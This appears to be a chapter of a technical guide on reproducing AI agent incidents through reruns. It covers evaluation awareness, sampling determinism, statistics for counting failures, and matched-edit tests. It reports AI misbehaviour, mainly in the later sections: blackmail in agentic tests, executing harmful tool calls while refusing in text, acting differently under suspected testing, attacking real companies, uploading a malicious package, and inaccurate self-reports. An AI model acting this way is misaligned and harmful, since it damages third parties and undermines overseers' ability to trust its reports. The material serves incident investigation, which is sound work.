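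The predictions were rough but useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the 2023 conversations contain no requests for it.

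An outside investigator usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled.

The method's errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of failure linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, with two user messages or fewer in about 67 per cent, and they contain nothing like a long session with tools. So an outsider can use public chats to estimate how often a chatbot gives a particular kind of bad answer, but would need the shop's records to reproduce the refund incident. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models through OpenAI's full safety software, which an outsider with ordinary API access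 would not have.

### When the model takes the rerun for a test

An artificial environment can itself change how a model behaves. A model may notice that the customer is called "Test User", that the shop has only three orders, or that its emails never get an answer, and conclude that it is being tested. This belief, whether right or wrong, is called *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves better under observation may decline a refund it would have paid in deployment. It may also behave worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences, and pay out the 480 dollars for a reason the deployed agent never had.

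The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said it believed the deployment was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it thought it was in an evaluation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs were grouped by what the model said, rather than assigned a belief in advance. A more cautious line of reasoning could have produced both the suspicion and the restraint. The model is also old. In the newer *AM-Bench* tests, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of runs under full conditions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

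Several recent studies found that a model's awareness of being tested has a limited effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and others, who found that compliance differed by more than 1 per cent between situations where a model had reason to think it was observed and situations where it did not in only 5 of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and others, who found that a model's behaviour changes little when it says that it may be in a test. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model said it might be in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

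Models can tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as one or the other, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of ordinary evaluation transcripts as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated deployments. The cues in the evaluations were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of one group of evaluations and in fewer than 0.02 per cent of both real and simulated conversations. Real prefixes therefore remove most of the cues, at least when the rerun stops after one reply.

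*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models judge 746 transcripts. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, and newer models from the same company did better. All the judges rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and this bias remained after another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. An investigator who uses a model to check whether a rerun looks real should therefore compare the rerun with real sessions from the same family of models.

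These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it or acting on it. Reading the rerun's reasoning for phrases like "this may be a test" is a sensible first check, though it can miss awareness that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models examined.

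*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An unusual, high-stakes request might make a model suspect a test in real use too, so a rerun should preserve that suspicion. Suspicion caused by the environment is an artefact of the test setup. To separate the two, the institute runs ordinary deployment tasks through its test scaffolding. An incident investigator can do the same with sessions that went well. If the model suspects a test more often in the rebuilt environment than in the original logs, something in that environment is causing the extra suspicion.

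Sometimes the deployed run was itself a test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Making the rerun look like real work would then remove a condition that may have contributed to the incident.

### Why a chat test can miss an agent's failure

The most drastic simplification is to remove the environment and ask the model in a chat what it would do. The engineer could ask, "Would you refund 480 dollars if the limit were 100?" and get a firm no. Several experiments suggest that this answer is poor evidence of what the model does when it has a refund tool.

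Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came as a plain chat message and in versions where the model had tools, such as one for wiring money or changing a student's grade. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it skipped a required approval. The table gives percentages for 384 harmful requests, and its last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat.

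| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

Qwen refused three-quarters of the requests in chat, then carried out about half of the ones it had refused when it had tools. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used its tools. It made a call for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

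The tool versions also differed in wording, since they named the tools to use, so the gap is not purely an effect of having tools. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt cut Gemma's gap from 25 to 3 per cent, but Qwen's only from 63 to 39.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activations, where earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction. Activation along that direction was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models, and weaker activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The weakened signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

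A model can refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports instances of this in all six models tested, and 219 cases remained even with a system prompt that stressed safety. A rerun therefore has to be scored from its tool calls, because someone reading only the replies would mark these cases as refusals.

Training can produce a similar split. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. On ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the resulting models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still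 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models seemed well behaved on the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt related to code.

These were small experiments on models that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues note that in 2025 MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found the same kind of context-dependent misalignment in a model after it was trained on human feedback. If a coding agent sabotages a repository and the same model answers every ethical question in a chat correctly, those answers are only weak evidence that the model is aligned. The investigator still has to rerun the model on the repository, with the same files and the same failing tests, and see what it does.

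## Rerunning the case: sampling settings and the number of reruns

The engineer in the refund case has now restored the model, the system prompt, the compacted conversation and the outdated policy page, and has a dummy payment service that cannot send money. The rebuilt run can still end differently from the deployed run, because the sampler draws each token at random. The engineer's chance of seeing the refund again depends on the sampling settings and the number of reruns.

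### What the sampling settings change

For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $z_i$. The sampler converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities for the next token. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the top-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the sampler always takes that token (*greedy decoding*). With *top-p* sampling, the sampler keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, and draws only from that group.

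The table gives invented probabilities, in per cent, for the refund agent's next action just after it reads the outdated page. For simplicity, each action is a single token.

| Next action | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague | 60 | 82.8 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Ask for the order number | 25 | 14.4 | 0 | 29.4 |
| Refund 480 dollars | 10 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
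| Decline | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the shop runs its agent at temperature 1, the agent gives the refund one time in ten. An engineer who reruns the case at temperature 0 will see the agent ask a colleague every time, no matter how many reruns they do. A top-p of 0.8 also rules out the refund. Temperature 0 can exaggerate a failure too. If the refund had been the top choice with a probability of 40 per cent, it would occur in every rerun. Chawla and Koul point out that greedy decoding can consistently choose a wrong answer.

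Temperature 0 can also make one of several causes look like the only one. Suppose the agent writes a line of reasoning before it acts. At temperature 1, it notes in 50 per cent of runs that the page allows 500 dollars, and it pays. In 30 per cent it notes that the customer has waited three weeks and deserves the money, and it also pays. In the other 20 per cent it asks a colleague. At temperature 0 it always pays and always mentions the page, so the engineer corrects the page. The agent's most likely line is now that the page allows only 100 dollars, so at temperature 0 it always refuses. The deployed agent, which runs at temperature 1, still pays in 30 per cent of runs because of the long wait.

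Using the deployed settings is therefore safest, and with many current models the engineer has no choice. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature or top-p on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the *Claude Platform release notes* warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error for the same settings. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, advises leaving temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects it. These restrictions help the engineer, because the deployed run must have used the defaults too.

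Reasoning effort is often the only setting left to adjust. It acts outside the sampler, by changing which considerations are in the model's context when it decides. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, the share of agents that joined the message board varied with reasoning effort, so a rerun at one level is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels, from low to max.

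The default effort can also change between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify an effort runs at medium, whereas on Opus 5 it ran at high. Setting the same effort explicitly isn't enough, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting. An engineer who has to use the newer model should try several levels and compare the length of its reasoning with the length in the log.

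### Why identical requests differ at temperature 0

A shared server usually doesn't return the same answer every time at temperature 0, although engineers often choose that setting because they expect it to. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives the standard explanation.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the first sum has too few digits to include the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chip splits into blocks. Servers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects how the software splits the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so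 the same request can get slightly different scores at different times. As with quantisation, that can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

Many engineers attribute differences between reruns to the GPU's parallel threads, which can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results. It argues that a language model's ordinary computation includes no step that depends on which thread finishes first. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such steps as a source of variation because some libraries use them for speed, so whether thread order matters may depend on the software.

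To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched.

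If the rarer wording had led an agent to a harmful tool call, the failure would have occurred in under 1 per cent of runs at temperature 0, and an engineer who tried a few times would probably have missed it. The effect can be larger in models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, and that batch size, GPU count and GPU version all affect the output.

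The server's cache is another source of variation. It lets the server reuse intermediate results for text it has already processed, which for an agent is nearly all of the input. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 multi-turn episodes of tool use, at temperature 0, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time so that the batch could not vary. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability. With the cache on, the outputs often differed from the freshly computed ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, they differed in 37.4 per cent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5 per cent with 4-bit weights.

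When the researchers restored the state of the cache, each way of running the model gave the same output every time, though the two outputs still differed. The cached run was deterministic, but its output depended on the state of the cache, which isn't in the request. In the refund case, the deployed agent was probably working from a warm cache, while an engineer who pastes in the logged context starts with a cold one. On a private server, the engineer can warm the cache roughly as deployment did by sending the session's requests in their original order. Clearing the cache needs more care, because in the serving program llama.cpp, the command to erase it reported success but left it in place.

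These figures come from a small model on software that people mostly run themselves, so large commercial services may vary less or more. On individual school maths problems, the cache changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. An investigator has only one case, so changes to individual answers matter more than overall accuracy.

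An investigator who has the weights can make reruns exactly repeatable, but they take longer. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two deterministic versions. SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the same approach, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the loss of throughput as 61.5 per cent for the lab's version and about 34 per cent for SGLang's. The first figure appears to be the increase in running time, from 26 seconds to 42, which would be a 38 per cent loss of throughput.

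Lost throughput is a bigger obstacle for a commercial provider. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports that controlling the sizes in which the server does its calculations gives 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than earlier deterministic methods. If methods like this spread, more providers might offer exact repeats. But because an exact repeat gives the same answer each time, it can't show how often the deployed service, with its changing load, would give that answer.

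### What a seed or a fingerprint guarantees

Above temperature 0, the sampler also needs random numbers. Software generates them from a starting value, the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the sampler's random choices, which a seed controls, from differences due to batch size, which require changes to the serving software. An engineer needs both the seed and those changes to repeat a run exactly.

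OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that customers who set a seed and keep every other parameter the same get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Responses include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says the fingerprint changes when the customer alters the request parameters or when the company updates its servers' numerical configuration, which may happen a few times a year. Even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match, there is a small chance that the response will differ. Microsoft's documentation, however, says that variation is "not uncommon" when seed and fingerprint match, and that requests with a higher limit on output length generally give less deterministic responses.

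If the fingerprints differ, the rerun probably used a different configuration from the deployed run. A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence that the configurations were the same, because nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it reflects batch size or cache state. Neither the seed nor the fingerprint guarantees an exact rerun, and customers may soon be unable to set a seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer notes that the newer interface has no seed parameter and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

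An engineer who wants to know how often the refund happens should use a different seed for each rerun, because 20 reruns with the same seed are close to one rerun repeated 20 times.

### Scoring the recorded output first

Before counting failures, the engineer should check whether the rebuilt run could plausibly have produced what the deployed run produced. The check generates no text and runs no tools. The engineer feeds the model the rebuilt context $c$ followed by the recorded output, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each recorded token $x_t$, given everything before it. Adding the logarithms gives a score for the whole output:

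$$L(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recorded output has 200 tokens and that the log kept their log probabilities, which average −0.35 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) per token. In the rebuilt run, the same tokens average −0.90. The totals are −70 and −180, and the gap of 110 nats means the rebuilt run gives this output a probability about $10^{48}$ times smaller. Some part of the rebuilt run is wrong, so counting how often the output recurs across reruns would measure the wrong system.

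Rounding differences are far too small to explain a gap like that. Thinking Machines Lab compared a model's token probabilities under its training software and its serving software, and found a divergence of around 0.001, with occasional spikes. If that is a per-token average in nats, the total over 200 tokens would be about 0.2. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but does affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, so an output with many tokens in that range will vary more. The engineer can measure the normal variation by scoring the same output several times under different server loads.

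The token-by-token scores also help to find the fault. If every token is a little less likely than it was, the likely cause is the weights, their precision, or a temperature that the serving software applied before it logged the probabilities. If most of the gap comes from a few tokens, those tokens can help identify the cause. In the refund case, a steep drop at "500" would suggest that the policy page is missing from the rebuilt context. The engineer can put the page back, score again and see whether the gap closes, which takes much less compute than 20 full reruns.

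Few logs keep the original probabilities. Without them, the engineer can generate fresh outputs from the rebuilt run and compare their average score with the recorded output's. *API-TAIL* makes much the same comparison in its test for substituted models. The recorded output may score somewhat worse because a failure is often an unlikely event. If the model takes the harmful step once in 1,000 runs, that step lowers the score by about 7 nats, since $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, not by 110.

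Errors can remain even when the score is good. Context that had no influence on the output could be missing without affecting the score. In a long output, the average can also hide a problem at the one token that mattered. A difference of seven nats at one token changes the average over 2,000 tokens by only 0.0035, so the engineer should check the tokens that began the refund separately.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

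An investigator with open weights can compute the score directly, but commercial interfaces often make this impossible. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes an option that returns probabilities for the tokens a model generates and a few of the most likely alternatives, but not for text that the customer supplies. Many reasoning models don't support this option. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". An engineer might try feeding the recorded output back piece by piece and asking for one more token each time, but that requires the model to continue a reply the customer has started, and Haiku 5.5 can reject such requests.

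The provider can still do the check, so the engineer should ask for it. Meanwhile, the number of input tokens is an easy substitute, because OpenAI's responses include it and many harnesses log it. If the rebuilt request is 1,900 tokens shorter than the logged one, something the length of a policy page is probably missing. An equal count suggests that the text is the same but doesn't prove it, and it is weak evidence if the two models split text into tokens differently, as Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor do.

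Some of Anthropic's models allow a stricter test, although Anthropic did not design it for this purpose. When a customer sends a model's earlier reasoning back to it, the interface checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced that reasoning. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, enforces this check for every account and returns an error if the check fails. An engineer who still has the recorded reasoning can therefore send it with the rebuilt context, and an error suggests that the context differs from the original.

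Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it. If an outside investigator sends it from any other account, the interface drops it before it reaches the model. The request still succeeds, so the investigator would get a normal answer from an incomplete context.

Finally, the engineer can test the rebuilt run by replaying several turns from before the failure, perhaps ten times each, and comparing the results with the log. If the rebuilt agent seldom picks the same tools and search terms as the deployed agent, something is missing from its context. This test is less sensitive than scoring the tokens and needs far more model calls, but it works on any model the engineer can still query.

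### How many reruns are enough

As with the faulty servers, the chance that $n$ independent reruns include no failure is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the failure rate of the whole rebuilt run. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean reruns still allow at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Reruns without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed (per cent) |
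|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 299 | 1.0 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 |

Twenty clean reruns are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9 per cent. At that rate, a shop that gets 1,000 such requests a month would issue about 139 wrongful refunds. The equation behind the table also gives the number of reruns needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, that number is 2,995.

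When some reruns fail, the range of plausible failure rates is still wide. If the agent pays in 3 of 20 reruns, the best estimate of the failure rate is 15 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. Suppose the engineer then edits the system prompt and gets no failures in another 20 reruns. If the edit had no effect, three failures spread at random over the 40 runs would all land in the first 20 about 11.5 per cent of the time. The edit may well have helped, but 40 runs are not enough to be confident that it did.

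The engineer should also decide on the number of reruns in advance. Stopping at the first failure and reporting one failure in however many runs it took overstates the rate on average, because a failure that happens early by chance produces a very high estimate. For a true rate of 1 per cent, estimates made this way average about 4.7 per cent.

All of this assumes that the reruns are independent, which they may not be if they share a seed, a server or a cache. Watermarking may also make them dependent. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's sampler will choose between equally suitable words using a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of an ordinary random number generator, so that software can later detect the pattern.

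Reruns from the same context have the same preceding words, so they may make the same first choice more often than independent draws would. This is only an inference, since Anthropic doesn't discuss reruns, and the watermark may have no effect on a decision as consequential as a refund. Starting some reruns a turn earlier is a sensible precaution, because it lets the words just before the decision vary.

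### When a failure needs several unlikely steps

Some failures are rare because several unlikely things have to happen in a row. In the refund case, suppose the summary has to omit the new limit, the search has to return the outdated page, and the agent has to pay without asking a colleague. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the sequence happens on average once in 1,000 runs, which again means 2,995 reruns from the beginning.

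Resuming just before the last step, with the faulty summary and the outdated page already in the context, takes only 29 reruns. But those reruns explain only why the agent paid after reading the old page, not why the summary lost the limit or why the search returned the wrong copy. The shop may find either of those easier to fix.

The engineer can also measure the failure rate of each step separately, with one set of reruns starting just before compaction, another just before the search and another just before the payment. The product of the three rates estimates the rate for the whole sequence. With 100 reruns from each point, 300 in all, this estimate is about as precise as one from 3,000 full runs, and the separate rates show which of the three failures is least likely.

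This estimate treats the recorded summary as typical of summaries that omit the limit, although another such summary might make the agent more or less cautious. It also leaves out other routes to the same refund, such as a summary that includes an approval no manager gave. Only reruns from the beginning would include those routes.

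## Testing whether the rerun fails for the same cause

Suppose the engineer reruns the rebuilt refund case 50 times, and the agent pays out 12 times. The engineer then goes back to the stripped rerun, which has only the model, the customer's message and the refund tool, and the agent pays out in 15 of 50 runs. (All the shop's numbers are invented.) Chance could easily explain the gap between 24 and 30 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the stripped rerun's true rate could be from 11 points lower than the rebuilt run's to 23 points higher. The stripped rerun is quicker and cheaper, so the engineer may be tempted to use it for everything that follows.

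Similar failure rates don't show that the two versions fail for the same cause, because a failure rate counts every refund, whatever led to it. The rebuilt run can end in a refund because a page allows it, while the stripped-down rerun can end in one because nothing forbids it. Running each version 500 times would give the engineer more precise rates but no more information about what causes the refunds.

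### The matched-change test

Two runs that fail for the same cause should respond alike when someone changes that cause. To use this as a test, the engineer first states the suspected cause precisely enough to edit it. If the suspected cause is "the agent paid because the search result gave a limit of 500 dollars", the engineer can change 500 to 100 on the page and leave everything else alone, whereas "the agent is too compliant" doesn't identify anything to edit.

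The engineer runs the rebuilt case with and without the edit, makes the matching edit in the stripped rerun, and compares the effects. If $x$ is the suspected cause, $x'$ is its replacement, and $F$ is the failure, the two effects are

$$\Delta_R = P_R(F \mid x) - P_R(F \mid x'), \qquad \Delta_S = P_S(F \mid x) - P_S(F \mid x'),$$

where $R$ stands for the rebuilt run and $S$ for the stripped rerun. If $\Delta_R$ is large and $\Delta_S$ is close to zero, the stripped rerun is failing for some other cause. If the two effects are similar, the engineer has some evidence that the stripped rerun is a fair substitute for studying this cause, though two different causes can respond to the same edit.

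The stripped rerun often doesn't contain the suspected cause. The engineer can then rule it out as the cause of that rerun's failure without editing anything, because a page that isn't in the context can't be producing the refunds. When adding something stops the stripped rerun from failing, the engineer should check whether the rebuilt run already has it. If the rebuilt run has it and still fails, its absence didn't cause the incident.

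The edit should be narrow. An instruction never to issue refunds would stop the failure in both runs whatever the cause, so it wouldn't show whether they fail for the same cause. An irrelevant edit of about the same size, such as changing the shop's opening hours on the policy page, is a useful control. If the refunds become rarer after that edit too, the model is reacting to something other than the limit.

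### The refund case, out of fifty

The engineer corrects the policy page in one set of reruns and restores the lost message about the new limit in another. The engineer adds the shop's system prompt to the stripped rerun. The intervals are 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals.

| Run | Refunds in 50 runs | Rate (per cent) | Interval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt, as recorded | 12 | 24 | 14.3 to 37.4 |
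| Rebuilt, policy page corrected | 1 | 2 | 0.4 to 10.5 |
| Rebuilt, lost message restored | 2 | 4 | 1.1 to 13.5 |
| Stripped, as first run | 15 | 30 | 19.1 to 43.8 |
| Stripped, system prompt added | 0 | 0 | 0 to 7.1 |

Correcting the page cuts the rebuilt run's failure rate by 22 percentage points (interval 9 to 36), and restoring the message cuts it by 20 (6 to 34). These cuts add up to 42 points, more than the original failure rate of 24%, because most of the refunds needed both the outdated page and the missing message. Fixing either one prevents those refunds, so the failure can't be divided into a share caused by each. One refund remained after correcting the page and two after restoring the message, a difference too small to mean anything.

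With the corrected page in its context, which clearly sets a limit of 100 dollars, the agent still paid a refund above the limit in one of 50 runs. That refund is the only remaining evidence in these runs for the engineer's original theory that the model pays out whatever a customer asks for. The interval allows a rate of up to 10.5 per cent, so the theory may explain a few refunds, but not most of them.

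Adding the system prompt to the stripped rerun cuts its failure rate by 30 points (17 to 44), the largest effect in the table. The agent now has an instruction to follow a limit, can't look the limit up, and asks a colleague. But the deployed agent already had that system prompt, and so did the rebuilt run in all 50 reruns, including the 12 that ended in a refund. An engineer with only these two rows would miss this and conclude that the agent needs a firmer refund rule in its system prompt.

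The rebuilt run points to repairs elsewhere. The search tool returned an outdated page, and the harness's summary dropped the new limit. Repairing the search tool alone would prevent nearly all refunds of this kind, but the harness could still lose the next rule someone gives mid-conversation, so the shop probably wants both repairs. Before choosing, the engineer can run a version with the page corrected and the message restored. If refunds still occur, they have a cause that neither repair would fix.

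### Edited transcripts of real attacks

In September 2026 Anthropic published such tests on its own incidents. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target computer. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic used prefix replay from shortly before a harmful act, edited the evidence the model saw, and had a language model judge whether the tested model still took the action. When the continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model wrote the tool results.

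In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it. The model might not have recognised that the company was real, or it might have treated the exercise as authorising the attack. Anthropic made edits to test both explanations. The table gives the percentage of reruns in which the model acted against the company.

| Edit to the transcript | Only read data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
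|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Banner on the company's system saying access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0 | 0 |

Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the total, while the banner cut it from about 69 to 23 per cent. This is good evidence for the second explanation. The domain record also served as a control, showing that inserting new material doesn't reduce attacks by itself. The bottom row is less informative, since an explicit prohibition might well stop a model whatever its reason for attacking.

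The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning, which suggests the obvious fix of giving it better evidence of what is real.

Anthropic added clues that the target was real, such as certificate details from real servers, at the point where the model was about to settle on the upload. The clues raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without them. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to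 upload in 22 per cent of reruns.

#### Where an edit sits

The effect of an edit also depends on its position. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, and it stopped in 40 per cent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the next action. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already begun.

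A stripped rerun is short, so anything the engineer adds sits close to the decision. In the refund case, the added system prompt came just before the customer's message, while in the deployed run a long conversation separated the two. Some of the 30-point effect may come from the prompt's position. An engineer who makes matched edits should place them the same distance from the harmful act in both runs, or at least try more than one distance.

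Inserting text can itself change the result, too. A third model, an internal research model, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the recorded ending was lucky. With a fictitious company name, it never backed off. Anthropic also tried writing the start of the model's reasoning. A sentence saying the situation was real raised the back-off rate to 100 per cent, and a neutral sentence raised it to 14 per cent. Without the neutral sentence, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the content of the other sentence.

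#### A replication that fails under a correct belief

Anthropic also built a new capture-the-flag scenario on a simulated internet, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way, much as Mythos 5 had in the real incident.

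In the replication, however, the model was right that it was in a simulation. Acting carelessly after correctly spotting a simulation is different from explaining away evidence of the real internet. So although the model's actions and many of its written reasons match those in the original incident, it could still have misbehaved for a different reason. Anthropic treats these results with caution partly because of this, and partly because the automated auditor that ran the scenario was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

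Anthropic, too, could simulate only parts of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can lead to the attack. Tests on OpenAI's model would be needed to find out whether its agents attacked for the same reason.

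### Comparing what the model wrote

Reading the model's written reasoning takes much less work than another set of reruns, so the engineer can start by sorting the reasons given in the 12 rebuilt failures and the 15 stripped ones. If the 500-dollar limit appears in the reasoning for most of the rebuilt failures, and the customer's waiting time appears in the reasoning for the stripped ones, the engineer has good reason to suspect two causes. Matching reasons are weaker evidence of a single cause, because a model's written reasons can have little influence on what it does.

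In July 2026, Anthropic said, based on the models' written reasoning, that its incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, saying that it should not have been so confident about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In one test, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the conversation around it, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79 per cent of the results evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had identified such evidence in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the preceding context biased its interpretation.

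Questioning the model afterwards has similar problems. Anthropic paused the transcripts at various points, inserted a question and recorded the answer. Opus 4.7 said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model said every time that it did not. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers when the question was an ordinary one and in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as private.

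A model can also state a principle that has no effect on its actions. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it would do.

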